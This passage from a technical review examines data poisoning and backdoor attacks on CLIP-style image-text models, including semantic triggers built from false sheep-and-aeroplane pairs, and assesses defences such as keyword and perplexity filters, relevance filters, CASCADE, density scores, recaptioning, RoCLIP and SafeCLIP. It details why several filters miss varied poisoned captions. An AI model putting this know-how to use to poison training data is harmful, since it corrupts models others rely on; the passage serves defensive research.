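| The yard | "A cat suddenly chased the small butterfly" | 17.8% | 30.0% |
| Two elements | "The butterfly is in the backyard" | 0.0% | 2.0% |
| A similar scene | "A dog in the yard chased a butterfly" | 6.2% | 8.0% |
| An unrelated scene | "A red and white jet flying with some white clouds" | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The word "butterfly" is not enough to set off the attack, because a butterfly in a backyard almost never does, but it may be necessary. Of the four prompt types that lack one element, those without the butterfly set off the attack least often in both models. However, removing the word also removes the animal, so the result fits a learned meaning equally well. A prompt such as "A cat in the yard chased a red admiral" would keep the animal and drop the word, but the paper reports no such test.

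The model also had to learn which prompts fall outside the trigger's meaning. Chen and colleagues trained it to behave normally on fragments of the trigger prompts. Without that training, fragments set off the attack about 78% of the time in version 1.5 and 81% in XL. With the amount of training they chose, the rates fell to 3.0% and 5.7%, and the attack still succeeded on complete prompts. An attack can therefore succeed on 100% of paraphrases even when its trigger is far broader than the intended scene, and only testing prompts about related scenes can reveal the difference.

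Chen and colleagues also varied the number of trigger wordings. With only a few, the success rate was low or unstable, and it approached 100% as they added more. The setup suggests that they kept the number of training steps the same. If so, each wording was repeated more often when there were fewer of them. The experiment would then directly compare repeating a caption with varying it, and the outcome agrees with the derivation for a linear encoder.

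Their explanation of why paraphrases work resembles that derivation too. Let $c$ and $c'$ be the text encoder's outputs for two prompts and $W$ an edited matrix. Then

$$\lVert Wc' - Wc \rVert \le \lVert W \rVert\,\lVert c' - c \rVert$$

If CLIP gives two prompts nearly the same embeddings, the edited matrix must produce nearly the same output for both, whether or not they mean the same thing. The inequality sets only an upper limit on how much the outputs can differ, so it can't predict how often a particular prompt will set off the attack. In XL, prompts without a cat set off the attack in 37.8% of cases and prompts about similar scenes in 8.0%, although both groups had an average CLIP similarity to the trigger of 0.91. Similarity scores therefore can't replace the search results.

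An association trained on several wordings can extend to wordings that nobody trained on. This result depends on CLIP's text encoder, and it is the main one that carries over to contrastive training. The success rates don't carry over, because Chen and colleagues chose the training objective and their attack didn't have to compete with truthful captions about cats and butterflies. Their text encoder was also frozen, so the closest comparison is the version of Yang and colleagues' attack that freezes it too. In ordinary contrastive training, the text encoder changes and can learn to respond to a word that the wordings share.

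### Spread to related concepts

Data poisoning can also affect concepts that the attacker didn't choose. One attack on Stable Diffusion XL needed fewer than 100 poisoned training samples to control what the model drew for a chosen prompt, and the effects spread to related concepts. The poisoned images looked the same as ordinary ones.

So few poisoned samples can work because image generators train on billions of samples but typically see only thousands for any one concept. The poisoned samples compete only with those thousands, which agrees with the earlier argument about dilution.

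Contrastive training should also produce some spread, since a caption about goats overlaps with one about sheep in both meaning and typical scenery. The amount may differ from that in an image generator, which learns to draw a picture from each caption separately, because a CLIP-style model also has to tell the captions in a batch apart. When a truthful goat pair is in the batch, training pulls the goat caption back towards goats and pushes it away from any aeroplane photograph in the same batch. Concepts with few truthful pairs get less of this correction, so rare relatives of the source meaning, such as mouflon or ibex, belong in the related set alongside goats.

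Spread to related concepts makes the attack easier to notice, because people searching for goats will also see aeroplanes. It may also let a tester who doesn't know the source meaning find it by searching for a related concept. But a high score on related concepts weakens a paper's claim that the trigger is one particular meaning.

Generative vision-language models, which write text about images, can learn visual concepts as triggers. *Concept-Guided Backdoor Attack on Vision Language Models* (Shen, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) trained LLaVA to insert a preset phrase into its caption whenever a photograph showed a chosen concept. This attack succeeded in 95.8% to 100% of cases on three datasets. A second attack made models misname cats, although no cats appeared in the backdoor training data. In both cases, however, the attacker controlled the training itself.

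## Why keyword filters and text-only checks miss these captions

A keyword filter drops every pair whose caption contains a listed string, which works very well against a fixed trigger. Yao and colleagues built a backdoor around the string "zx", which appeared in all 100 poisoned captions. A filter for "zx" would remove all of them, along with a few legitimate captions about ZX Spectrum computers and Kawasaki motorcycles. The defender has to discover the string first, but a simple count should reveal a rare string that keeps appearing beside photographs of boats.

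### Filtering by keyword

Varied captions about sheep share no trigger string, and their words are ordinary. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a dataset holds 125 poisoned captions about sheep, 80 of which contain the word "sheep". It also holds 2,500 clean captions about sheep, 2,000 of which contain the word.

| Filter | Poisoned captions removed | Clean captions removed | Poisoned share of removals | Sheep captions left |
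|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | – | 125 poisoned, 2,500 clean |
| "sheep" | 80 (64%) | 2,000 | 3.8% | 45 poisoned, 500 clean |
| "sheep" and a long list of related words | 120 (96%) | 3,200 | 3.6% | 5 poisoned, 50 clean |

The first filter removes 64% of the poisoned captions, but under 4% of the captions it removes are poisoned. It removes an even larger share of the clean captions, because they use the plain name more often, so the poisoned share of the sheep captions rises from 4.8% to 8.3%. In a linear encoder, the ratio of poisoned to clean pairs determines which way a caption moves, so the filter could strengthen the poisoned association for wordings such as "lambs". The drop from 125 poisoned pairs to 45 works against this effect.

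The longer list stops most of the attack by removing almost all captions about sheep. Only 50 clean ones remain, too few for the model to learn much about the animal. The list also removes 750 captions about other things, since "lamb" occurs in recipes, "ram" in advertisements for pickup trucks and "flock" in captions about birds. A filter that matches strings inside longer words also removes captions that mention Lamborghinis, while one that matches only whole words misses "lambs" unless the list includes the plural.

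Real captions vary in the same way. *Improving CLIP Training with Language Rewrites* (2023) reprints the five captions of one COCO photograph. Two mention sheep, one mentions lambs and one calls the animals goats. The fifth is "Some animals are standing on a dirt path". A filter for "sheep" matches only two of the five, and even a full list of animal names would miss the fifth.

A defender who already suspects captions about sheep is in a much better position, because they can search for them. Yang and colleagues found the sheep in Visual Genome with three keywords. In the example, a search for "sheep" returns 2,080 pairs. A person who spent five seconds on each photograph would finish in about three hours and would easily notice an aeroplane. A random sample of 100 would probably be enough, since it would contain at least one poisoned pair 98% of the time. If the dataset had 20,000 clean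 captions with the word instead of 2,000, that chance would fall to 33%.

Usually nobody knows which concept to inspect. *Demystifying CLIP Data* (Xu, Xie and colleagues, 2023) matched web captions to a list of 500,000 words and phrases, about 386,000 of which occurred at least once. Looking at up to 100 photographs for each one that occurred could take more than 50,000 hours.

A filter that checks only the text can't separate poisoned pairs from clean ones, either. Yang and colleagues reused clean captions, so a true pair and a false pair with the same caption get the same score, and the filter must keep both or drop both.

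### What dataset pipelines do with text

OpenAI collected CLIP's training data by searching for image-text pairs whose text contained one of 500,000 queries and keeping up to 20,000 pairs per query. It published few other details. Xu and colleagues, most of them at Meta, reconstructed the procedure as MetaCLIP and published each step. They did not test it on poisoned data, so the last column of the table is an inference from their rules.

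| Step | Rule | Likely effect on poisoned sheep captions |
|---|---|---|
| Language identification | Keep English text | None |
| Blocked words and sites | Drop captions with sexual or otherwise unsafe keywords, and links to illegal domains | None |
| Matching | Keep captions that contain an entry from the list of 500,000 | None, since the list includes ordinary nouns such as "sheep" and "lamb" |
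| Balancing | Thin out entries with more than 20,000 matches | Thins poisoned and clean captions of common concepts, and keeps all captions of rare ones |
| Image checks | Drop harmful images and near-copies | Ordinary aeroplanes pass, but repeated copies of one target photograph may not |

The matching step discards about half of the English pairs, mostly those with useless text such as dates. It is meant to keep fluent sentences, such as one about lambs on a hillside.

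Balancing can change the ratio of poisoned to clean pairs. If "sheep" occurs in 100,000 captions, the algorithm selects each of them through that entry with a probability of 20,000 / 100,000, or 0.2. When the poisoned and clean captions use the same words, balancing removes the same share of each and the ratio stays the same. But a caption usually matches several entries, and it stays if any one of them selects it. An entry with fewer than 20,000 matches selects all its captions. Captions that contain a less common word are therefore kept more often, and the poisoned share can rise or fall depending on whether poisoned or clean captions use such words more. An auditor has to measure the poisoning rate after balancing.

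Most of these steps run before the pipeline downloads any images. This saves a lot of storage, but checks at that stage can't detect that an image shows an aeroplane. Xu and colleagues also had people rate 100 random pairs from the balanced data and 100 from the unbalanced data. This is a reasonable test of general quality, but at the poisoning rate Yang and colleagues used on Flickr-PASCAL, a sample of 100 pairs would have only about an 8% chance of including a poisoned one.

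Developers still have good reasons to curate by text. With the same model size and 400 million pairs, MetaCLIP's data gave 65.5% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 62.9% for LAION-400M. When Xu and colleagues skipped MetaCLIP's balancing step and trained on all 1.6 billion matched pairs, accuracy fell to 61.9%. A team choosing a pipeline by accuracy alone might well pick one that never compares a caption with its picture.

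DataComp, a 2023 project that assembled 12.8 billion web pairs, and LAION instead filtered pairs with OpenAI's released CLIP model, according to Xu and colleagues. That filter uses the image as well as the text, so it might detect a false pair that a text rule cannot detect.

Later pipelines have extended both approaches. *Meta CLIP 2* applies the matching and balancing to 329 languages, which makes keyword filtering harder still because an English list of words for sheep catches nothing in Welsh or Turkish. *DINOv2 Meets Text* (2024) criticises MetaCLIP for balancing only the captions, and adds a second step that groups the images into clusters and samples from each. It argues that text-based selection would be enough if captions and images always agreed, but in a poisoned pair they don't. Neither step compares a caption with its image, so a false pair can count as a sheep in one and an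 aeroplane in the other without either rejecting it. A method from 2026, *What Does the Caption Really Say?*, keeps the 70% of pairs that CLIP rates as the best matches, ranks those by how well individual phrases fit the picture, and then keeps the highest-ranked pairs, leaving half of the original dataset.

### Looking for odd words

Text-only detectors look for text that seems out of place, without needing a list of keywords. They usually do this by measuring the text's perplexity, which is high when a language model predicts the text poorly. A perplexity of 400 means that the model's uncertainty about each next word was, on average, equivalent to a choice among 400 equally likely words.

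Qi, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *ONION*, used perplexity to find inserted trigger words. Their method removes each word of a sentence in turn and measures how much the perplexity falls:

$$f_i = p_0 - p_i$$

Here $p_0$ is the perplexity of the whole sentence and $p_i$ is its perplexity without word $i$. In "I really love cf this 3D movie", removing "cf" makes the sentence far more predictable, so "cf" gets a high score. ONION deletes words that score above a threshold from the inputs to a trained model. It doesn't clean the training data, although one could apply the same score to training captions.

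On a set of film reviews, ONION removed 76% of the rare trigger words in one attack on the language model BERT, and the attack's success rate fell by 60 percentage points. When the trigger was a fixed sentence, the rate fell by only 24 points, since deleting one word of a fluent sentence changes little. ONION can also mistake ordinary words for triggers. The word "soccer" in an unpoisoned review scored 86.90, slightly higher than the 86.88 for the inserted trigger "mb" in another review.

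A query about lambs on a hillside contains no inserted word for ONION to remove. If ONION deleted anything, it would most likely be an unusual but legitimate word such as "ewes", which would spoil the user's search. Qi and colleagues acknowledge that ONION has difficulty with triggers that aren't insertions, such as synonym choices or sentence structures. *Backdoor Learning on Sequence to Sequence Models* (2023) later confirmed part of this for models that turn one text into another. Against an attack that kept sentence structure intact, ONION missed far more poisoned examples than it found.

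Yao and colleagues ran the only test of ONION on poisoned CLIP captions described here. ONION detected about 3.2% of the poisoned samples, and they conclude that current text defences are inadequate for models like CLIP. The result is weak support for such a broad conclusion, and it isn't direct evidence about semantic triggers because the trigger was a fixed sentence, "Please return high-quality results." ONION had already handled this type of trigger poorly in its designers' own tests, but a plain search for the sentence would have found every poisoned caption. The detection rate is also hard to interpret because the paper doesn't report the threshold or how many clean captions ONION flagged.

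An older method, BKI, is closer to what a dataset auditor needs because it examines the training data. It looks for words that are frequent and influential in the trained model, then removes the examples that contain them. In the comparison by Qi and colleagues, BKI lowered attack success by 16 points on average, compared with 44 for ONION. Those attacks also used fixed triggers. If most poisoned captions contained "sheep", BKI might pick out that word, but removing every caption that contains it has the drawbacks shown in the first table. If the poisoning effect comes from many words, no single word may stand out.

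### Looking for odd sentences

A filter can also score whole captions by perplexity, which is lower for more predictable text. Yao and colleagues report an average perplexity of 408.89 for their machine-generated poisoned captions and 755.27 for original captions from the web. Web captions are often repetitive or ungrammatical, while the generated ones are short, regular sentences. A filter that dropped the least predictable captions would therefore tend to remove clean ones first.

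The two averages don't show how much the groups overlap. A few strings of garbled text can raise an average considerably, and many web captions may be as predictable as the generated ones. A better comparison would match each generated caption with a clean one of similar length on the same subject and report the full range of scores. The captions that Yang and colleagues reused don't need this test, because a copied sentence has the same perplexity as the original.

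A filter that instead drops suspiciously fluent text would remove many of the most useful captions. It would also remove captions that developers have rewritten with a language model to improve training. *Improving CLIP Training with Language Rewrites* studies this practice.

Yao and colleagues also suggest using a language model such as BERT to flag poisoned captions, which may read well but describe a background that doesn't suit the subject. They haven't tested this, and their own selector makes it less likely to work because it prefers captions whose backgrounds fit the class. Such a detector would be more likely to flag a clean caption about a lamb on a sofa than a poisoned one about a lamb in a field.

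### Duplicates and clusters

Searching for repeated text works against a careless attacker. Exact matching will find a caption that appears 35 times with one photograph. It would also find the sentences that Yang and colleagues reused, each of which appears with two different pictures. On the open web, a caption shared by different pictures is only a weak clue, because millions of unrelated images have captions such as "untitled photo". MetaCLIP removes duplicate text only when it belongs to the same image, so a sentence paired with both a sheep and an aeroplane would pass.

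Near-duplicate checks compare captions by the words they share. A common measure, Jaccard similarity, divides the number of distinct words two captions share by the number of distinct words in the two combined. "Two lambs graze on grass" and "Two lambs graze on a hillside" share four of seven distinct words, so their similarity is 0.57. "Two lambs graze on grass" and "A pair of young sheep feeding in a meadow" share none, so their similarity is 0.

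ToxicTextCLIP's filter uses this same measure to choose captions that differ from one another. This variety made the attack stronger, and it also means that a near-duplicate check would probably find few of the captions.

Grouping captions by their embeddings can match different wordings, such as "lambs" and "young sheep", but it also puts clean captions about sheep in the same group. Removing outliers from the group doesn't help much, because ToxicTextCLIP's captions sit close to the centre of their class. The filter would remove unusual clean captions and keep the poisoned ones. An auditor could instead look for an unnaturally dense centre, but stock-photo sites and shops that reuse caption templates would produce one too. Neither Yang and colleagues nor Yao and colleagues tested a cluster check on their poisoned captions.

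Poisoning also increases the number of captions that mention a concept, which a defender could detect by comparing one collection of web data with an earlier one. For a common concept, the increase is too small to stand out. If "sheep" normally occurs in 2,000 captions and the count varies only by chance, its standard deviation is about 45, so 80 extra captions are a rise of 1.8 standard deviations. Of the 386,000 entries that occurred in Xu and colleagues' data, about 14,000 would rise by at least 1.8 standard deviations without any poisoning. For a word that normally occurs in 100 captions, the same 80 would be a rise of eight standard deviations. Counting is therefore most promising for rare concepts, which also need the fewest poisoned pairs. News events and new products cause sudden rises too, so the defender would have to look at the photographs to tell whether a rise came from poisoning.

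## Checking whether captions match their images before training

A poisoned pair might combine a fluent, ordinary caption about lambs on a hillside with a photograph of an aeroplane. The poisoned pairs of Yao and colleagues and of Yang and colleagues all contain this kind of mismatch, which keyword and perplexity filters miss because they use only the text. A check that compares each caption with its image can find the mismatch without knowing the source meaning, and rewording the caption doesn't remove it.

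The captions that ToxicTextCLIP selects may even be easier to catch by comparing them with their images. It tends to pick captions in which everything suits the class, so they contain fewer unrelated details that might match the wrong picture by chance.

### The relevance filter

Yang and colleagues proposed checking captions against images as a defence against their own attack. A separate pretrained CLIP model, with a different image encoder from the one under attack, embeds each image and its caption. The filter drops pairs whose embeddings have a cosine distance above a threshold. On the poisoned Flickr-PASCAL data, the distances centred on about 0.75 for clean pairs and about 0.85 for poisoned pairs. The distances are large even for clean pairs because CLIP is trained only to score the right caption higher than the wrong ones.

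The team set the threshold at 0.80 and fine-tuned the model on the remaining pairs. The table shows how sheep queries then performed.

| Model | Hit@1 | Hit@5 | Hit@10 | MinRank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned, no filter | 0.280 | 0.864 | 0.936 | 2.2 |
| Poisoned, filtered before training | 0.000 | 0.008 | 0.016 | 49.6 |
| Pretrained, no fine-tuning | 0.000 | 0.008 | 0.032 | 47.9 |

After filtering, two of the 125 sheep queries returned an aeroplane in the first ten results, compared with four for the pretrained model. The filter probably returned the model to normal, which is all a defence needs to do. The paper concludes that filtering brought the scores below those of a "clean" model with a Hit@10 of 0.200, but that is identical to the baseline for randomly chosen captions, some of which describe aeroplanes. Filtering barely affected utility, with the right image appearing in the top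 ten for 97.0% of captions, compared with 97.1% for the clean model.

The paper doesn't report how many pairs of either kind the filter removed. Suppose the distances in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.03 (an invented figure). About 4.8% of each group would then fall on the wrong side of the threshold, so the filter would remove 119 of the 125 poisoned pairs and about 7,700 of the 161,000 clean ones.

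Six poisoned sheep captions remain, alongside about 119 of the 125 truthful labelled ones. The ratio of poisoned to truthful captions has fallen from 1:1 to about 1:20, which should greatly weaken the attack if dilution works as the linear derivation suggests.

### Why the threshold is hard to choose

Yang and colleagues could plot both distributions because they knew which pairs they had poisoned. They suggest that a defender label a random sample by hand and use it to choose the threshold. But at their poisoning rate, a sample of 1,000 pairs has only about a 54% chance of containing any poisoned pairs, so a defender would learn little from it about their distances. A defender could also shuffle the captions of a clean sample to create false pairs and measure their distances, though most of those pairs would combine unrelated subjects.

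The gap is much smaller when the two concepts are similar. If the target were goats instead of aeroplanes, the poisoned distances might centre on 0.77 (also an invented figure). With the same spread as before, a threshold of 0.80 would remove only 20 of the 125 poisoned pairs. Removing 119 would require a threshold of 0.72, which would also discard 84% of the clean data. Yang and colleagues published distances only for sheep and aeroplanes. They say that related objects may be easier to poison. Poisoned pairs that swap related objects are probably also harder to filter.

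Web captions cause the filter further trouble because they may give only the name of an event or a product, whereas people wrote the Flickr-PASCAL captions to describe the photographs. In *When Modalities Fail to Tango*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested the filter on Conceptual Captions, which has about 3.3 million pairs, against nine attacks, each poisoning 0.5% of the data. They scored pairs by CLIPScore, which is one minus the cosine distance that Yang and colleagues used.

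One of the nine was an adaptation of Yang and colleagues' attack. A randomly chosen poisoned pair looked more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one 99% of the time (an AUROC of 0.99). But a threshold low enough to catch all of the roughly 16,500 poisoned pairs, including the least suspicious, would also have discarded 55% of the clean pairs.

Most defenders don't need to catch every poisoned pair. CLIPScore caught between 88% and 94% of them in five of the attacks, at a threshold the paper doesn't state. If one poisoned pair in ten gets through, a common concept may have enough truthful captions to outweigh those that remain, but a rare concept may have too few.

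### CASCADE

Chen and colleagues designed a detector called CASCADE to reduce the number of clean pairs lost. It first estimates what each image's caption should have been. A small network taken from an image-captioning model turns the image's embedding into a predicted text embedding. If $x$ is the embedding of the image, $t$ that of its actual caption and $\hat t$ the predicted one, the consistency score is

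$$\Delta = \big|\cos(x,\hat t) - \cos(x,t)\big|$$

The similarities in this example are invented.

| Pair | Predicted caption | Actual caption | $\Delta$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photo of sheep, caption about lambs | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.02 |
| Dim photo of a barn, truthful caption | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| Photo of an aeroplane, caption about lambs | 0.31 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

A relevance filter with a maximum distance of 0.80 would discard the barn picture, because its similarity of 0.17 gives a distance of 0.83. CASCADE accounts for this picture being a poor match even for a good caption.

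In the second step, CASCADE fits a Gaussian mixture to the scores, treating them as a blend of three overlapping bell curves. It accepts a pair as clean if the probability that it belongs to the curve with the lowest scores is above 0.8. It marks the 100 highest-scoring pairs as suspected poison and leaves the rest undecided.

The third step, a conformal test, compares each undecided caption with the 100 suspected ones. CASCADE measures how far the caption lies on average from the suspected captions, and how far each suspected caption lies from the other 99. If $m$ suspected captions are at least as far out as the new one, then

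$$p = \frac{1+m}{101}$$

A caption about soup would probably lie farther out than all 100, which gives $p = 1/101$, or about 0.01. A caption about lambs might lie farther out than 60 of them but not the other 40, which gives $p = 41/101$, or about 0.41. With a cut-off of 0.05, CASCADE accepts the soup caption and discards the lamb caption.

In theory, the test accepts at most 5% of poisoned captions at that cut-off. This guarantee requires the suspected captions to resemble a random sample of all poisoned captions, but CASCADE picks the captions that match their images least, and some of these are clean. The team acknowledges that the condition holds only approximately. The guarantee also doesn't cover poisoned pairs that CASCADE accepted in the second step.

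### What full recall costs

In the main result, CASCADE has an average false positive rate of 5.79% when it catches every poisoned pair. The table shows how many clean pairs, out of about 3.28 million, are discarded at this and related rates.

| Test on Conceptual Captions | False positives at full recall | Clean pairs discarded |
|---|---|---|
| CLIPScore, average of nine attacks | 45.84% | 1,510,000 |
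| CASCADE, average of nine attacks | 5.79% | 190,000 |
| CASCADE, optimised image trigger | 8.76% | 288,000 |
| The same trigger with paraphrased captions | 10.99% | 361,000 |
| The same trigger with free descriptions | 11.38% | 374,000 |

CASCADE's average means losing between eleven and twelve clean pairs for each poisoned one. If the attacker poisoned only 0.01% of the data and the false positive rate stayed the same, the ratio would be about 580 to one. A defender could have people review the flagged pairs instead of discarding them, but at five seconds per pair, this would take nearly 290 hours in the average case. In practice, nobody could set the threshold for exactly full recall, because that requires knowing which pairs are poisoned.

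Models trained on the data that CASCADE kept were nearly as accurate on ImageNet as those from clean training (58.2% compared with 59.7%). The average attack success rate fell from 80.4% to 0.1%. The adaptation of Yang and colleagues' attack had succeeded only 17.8% of the time without a defence, so its fall to zero is less impressive than the average fall.

### Varied wording in the adaptive attacks

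Most of CASCADE's tests pair an altered image with a template caption that names the class the attacker wants the model to report. The paper describes all the attacks this way and doesn't explain how it adapted Yang and colleagues' attack, which used neither altered images nor template captions.

The last three rows of the table show attacks designed to evade CASCADE. Chen and colleagues optimised the image trigger so that altered pictures resembled the false captions, which weakens the first step. They then paraphrased the template captions, or replaced them with independently written descriptions of the class, so that the captions would cluster less tightly. Compared with the optimised trigger alone, paraphrasing raised the false positive rate by 2.2 percentage points, and independent descriptions raised it by 2.6. These figures are from the paper's table; its text gives a larger total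 rise over the ordinary attacks.

Varied wording thus made the poisoned pairs only slightly harder to detect. These experiments don't test a semantic trigger, though, because the same visual pattern triggers every attack. The varied captions describe the wrong output the attacker wants, and the paper includes no searches with reworded queries. Free descriptions also lowered the attack's success rate from 90.3% to 78.7% before any defence was applied. The team attributes the drop to natural descriptions giving the model a weaker and less consistent signal than template captions do.

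The results suggest that captions about one object stay close together in CLIP's text space after rewording. Poisoned captions about sheep should therefore cluster, but so would truthful ones. CASCADE's third step uses only the text, so it would probably discard a truthful caption about lambs that the second step had left undecided. If it discarded many truthful sheep captions, the few remaining poisoned ones would have more influence. An average false positive rate would hide this loss, so a tester should report the rate separately for captions that express the source meaning.

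The tests also used far more poisoned pairs than Yang and colleagues did. The lowest poisoning rate was 0.3%, or about 9,900 pairs. With only 125 poisoned pairs in a large web dataset, the 100 most mismatched pairs might be mostly accidental mismatches. CASCADE tolerates some clean captions in its suspected set. When the team made 80% of a 50-caption suspected set clean, the AUROC for the adaptation of Yang and colleagues' attack was still 0.91.

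### Looking for isolated images

Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*, found poisoned pairs without comparing captions with images at all. They train a CLIP-style model on the suspect data and then examine the pairs in random batches of 2,048. For each image, they measure the distance to its 16th-nearest neighbour among the image and text embeddings in the batch. One of their scores compares this distance, $d_k(q)$, with the same distance for each of the image's neighbours:

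$$\text{score}(q) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{o \in N_k(q)}\frac{d_k(q)}{d_k(o)}$$

Here $N_k(q)$ is the set of the $k$ nearest neighbours. If an image's 16th neighbour is 0.6 away and its neighbours' own 16th neighbours are 0.3 away, the score is 2. An image in an evenly populated region scores about 1. Images with an artificial trigger score high because the model places them in a separate region and few similar images appear in the same batch.

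The table gives results for this score with a ResNet-50 image encoder on the 2.3 million Conceptual Captions pairs that the team could still download.

| Attack | Poisoning rate | AUROC | False positives at 95% recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel patch with template captions | 0.01% | 0.9986 | 0.25% |
| Pixel patch on images whose real captions name the target | 0.07% | 0.9710 | 11.23% |
| One unaltered image with many captions about bananas | 0.01% | 0.9996 | 0.06% |

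The team then removed the 10% of pairs with the highest scores on a refined version of the measure and retrained the model. The attacks in the first and third rows fell from 100% success to zero, while ImageNet accuracy dropped by less than one percentage point. About 230 of the roughly 230,000 discarded pairs were poisoned. Removing 1% was enough for the patch. Scoring the dataset takes about 15 minutes on four data-centre GPUs, but training the model first takes roughly 100 GPU-hours.

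The third row resembles Attack I of Yang and colleagues, in which many sheep captions share one photograph of an aeroplane. Density would therefore probably expose that attack, even though the picture carries no trigger. Attack II uses many different photographs, and Huang and colleagues didn't test it. The image encoder receives only the picture, so aeroplanes with false captions should have similar neighbours and scores to those with true captions. If aeroplanes are rare in the data, the correctly captioned ones will look isolated too.

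The CASCADE paper reports an AUROC of 0.97 for a density score on its adaptation of Yang and colleagues' attack, but its comparison isn't reliable enough to be conclusive. For another attack, it gives the density score a 3.33% false positive rate at full recall and an AUROC of 0.845. These can't both be right, because that false positive rate implies an AUROC of at least 0.967. Seven of the paper's full-recall figures for two other detectors also match, to two decimal places, figures that Huang and colleagues reported for 95% recall at lower poisoning rates. The CLIPScore results show neither problem.

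### The birthday cake in Conceptual Captions

Huang and colleagues also ran their detector on the original Conceptual Captions, without adding any poison. Some of the highest-scoring images were placeholders with a notice that the image was no longer available, still paired with the old captions. They also found 798 similar pictures of a birthday cake with number-shaped candles, all with the same caption. These made up about 0.03% of the data, a larger share than the patch attack had needed.

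The team suspected that models had learned the cake as an accidental trigger. They used optimisation to reconstruct an image pattern that makes models associate other photographs with the cake caption. When added to ImageNet photographs, the pattern worked 92.4% of the time on their own model. A pattern reconstructed the same way worked 98.9% of the time on a public OpenCLIP model trained on a related set of 12 million pairs.

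Two control attempts to build a pattern for "great white shark" reached only 45.4% and 13.1%. These searches started from random values, whereas the cake search started from a picture of the cake, which may explain part of the difference. The result is still good evidence that repetition alone can create a backdoor.

A relevance filter would keep the image-text pairs in which the cake is a visual trigger, because their captions are true. A density check would probably miss varied photographs of aeroplanes with captions about sheep, so a defender worried about both problems needs both checks.

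The OpenCLIP result also matters for the relevance filter, which relies on a reference model. If that model has learned to link sheep with aeroplanes, it will give the poisoned pairs short distances and the filter will keep them. This is most likely when the reference model and the new dataset draw on the same web pages. A second reference model trained on unrelated data could expose the poisoned pairs by giving them longer distances, but neither Yang and colleagues nor Chen and colleagues tested a poisoned reference model.

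### Replacing the captions

A developer can also discard the web captions and have a captioning model write new ones from the images. A picture of an aeroplane that came with a caption about lambs would then get one about an aeroplane. This removes the attacker's text, whatever its wording, and turns the mismatched pair into a correct one that can be used for training. It requires no threshold or list of suspected concepts.

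The new caption has to come from the image. Language-model rewriting like that studied in *Improving CLIP Training with Language Rewrites* starts from the old text, so it would turn one false caption about lambs into another. The added wordings might even strengthen the attack. Keeping the web caption alongside the new one is only a partial defence, because the model still trains on the false pair.

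Replacing every caption requires running the captioning model on the whole dataset. If it processed 100 images a second, 400 million images would take 46 days on one machine. The new captions can also lose information from the web captions, because a picture may not show the name of a person, a place or a breed of sheep. The captioning model's mistakes also spread through the dataset. If it calls every lamb a sheep, a model trained on its captions will have little chance to learn the word "lamb". A developer could limit these problems by recaptioning only the pairs that a relevance filter flags, but would then have to choose a threshold for the filter again.

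Captioning models can also be attacked. *Object-oriented backdoor attack against image captioning* (2024) describes an attack that poisons a captioning model's training data so that the model gives unrelated captions to slightly altered pictures and normal captions to the rest. The attack in *CaptionFool* (Parekh, 2026) changes about 1.2% of an image's patches without poisoning the training data, and it produced a chosen caption 94% to 96% of the time. Both attacks depend on altered images, so recaptioning should still correct the caption of an unaltered photograph of an aeroplane, but it could give an altered one a false caption.

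## Defences during and after training

Some false pairs will get past the filters and new captions applied before training. A model's owner can also change the training so that these pairs do less harm, or repair the model afterwards. Researchers have mostly tested these methods on altered images, rare words and single photographs. The clearest result on a semantic trigger is that ordinary fine-tuning on clean pairs removed the association between sheep and aeroplanes almost at once.

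### Weakening false pairs during training

Yang, Gao and Mirzasoleiman proposed the defence RoCLIP alongside the poisoning tests described earlier. It relies on their observation that, early in training, the similarity between image and caption rises more slowly for false pairs than for true ones. RoCLIP keeps a changing pool of captions, equal in size to 2% of the dataset. In every third epoch, it pairs each image with the nearest caption in the pool instead of the image's own caption. A photograph of an aeroplane with a caption about lambs would then probably get one about an aeroplane.

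In epochs without matching, the model trains on the original pairs, including the false ones. With matching every third epoch, the attack succeeded on 2 of 16 photographs, compared with 15 without a defence. With matching every second epoch, it succeeded on none, but accuracy fell because the nearest caption in the pool is often only roughly right.

Yang, Gao and Mirzasoleiman (2023), in *Better Safe than Sorry*, found that when 0.01% of the data was poisoned, one epoch of ordinary training could be enough to make poisoned image-text pairs indistinguishable from clean ones by their similarity. SafeCLIP, their second defence, therefore tries to separate the two before most of the training begins.

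The defence first trains each encoder alone for five epochs, which groups photographs of aeroplanes together and captions about sheep together. It then trains on all the pairs once, at a hundredth of the usual learning rate, to loosely link the groups of images to the groups of captions. A photograph of an aeroplane with a caption about lambs should still have a low similarity, because few other pairs connect the image's group to the caption's.

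Like CASCADE, SafeCLIP then fits a mixture of bell curves (here, two) to the similarities. It treats a pair as safe if the pair has a probability above 0.9 of belonging to the curve centred on higher similarities. The model trains on safe pairs in the usual way. For risky pairs, it trains on the images and captions separately, so that it learns from both without learning that they belong together. After each epoch, SafeCLIP sorts the pairs again and enlarges the safe set by 1% of the dataset.

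On a million pairs from Conceptual Captions, SafeCLIP's first safe set held 11.4% of the data. Its poisoning rate was 0.000375%, or less than one of the 500 poisoned pairs, down from 0.05% in the full dataset. The success rate of the single-image attack fell from 93.75% to zero. But a second slow pass let 6.8% of the poisoned pairs into the safe set, compared with 0.09% after one pass, and SafeCLIP couldn't separate most of the poisoned pairs when they made up 0.5% of the data.

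Neither defence looks for a trigger, so both could in principle work against a semantic one, as long as the picture and caption belong to different groups. Similar concepts should be harder to separate, as they are for a relevance filter, but the RoCLIP paper reports that its defence remained effective on eight pairs of similar categories, such as dogs and cats.

Both defences also alter captions during training by replacing words with synonyms or deleting them. Deletion can remove a fixed trigger such as "zx". With a semantic trigger, synonyms might help the attacker, because the linear derivation implies that more wordings of a false caption spread the association further, but neither paper tests this. In one RoCLIP experiment, altering both images and captions without the caption pool cut the single-image attack's success rate from 75% to 12.5%, but the test used label sentences, not reworded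 queries.

Semantic Shield, a defence presented at the computer-vision conference CVPR in 2024, is designed to counter poisoning as well as backdoors. It uses information from a language model about what a caption's subject should look like, and discourages the image encoder from relying on regions that don't fit. It seems suited to false pairs that match aeroplane images with captions about sheep, since no part of an aeroplane looks like wool or hooves. Yao and colleagues did not include it in their tests of ToxicTextCLIP.

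### The defences against ToxicTextCLIP

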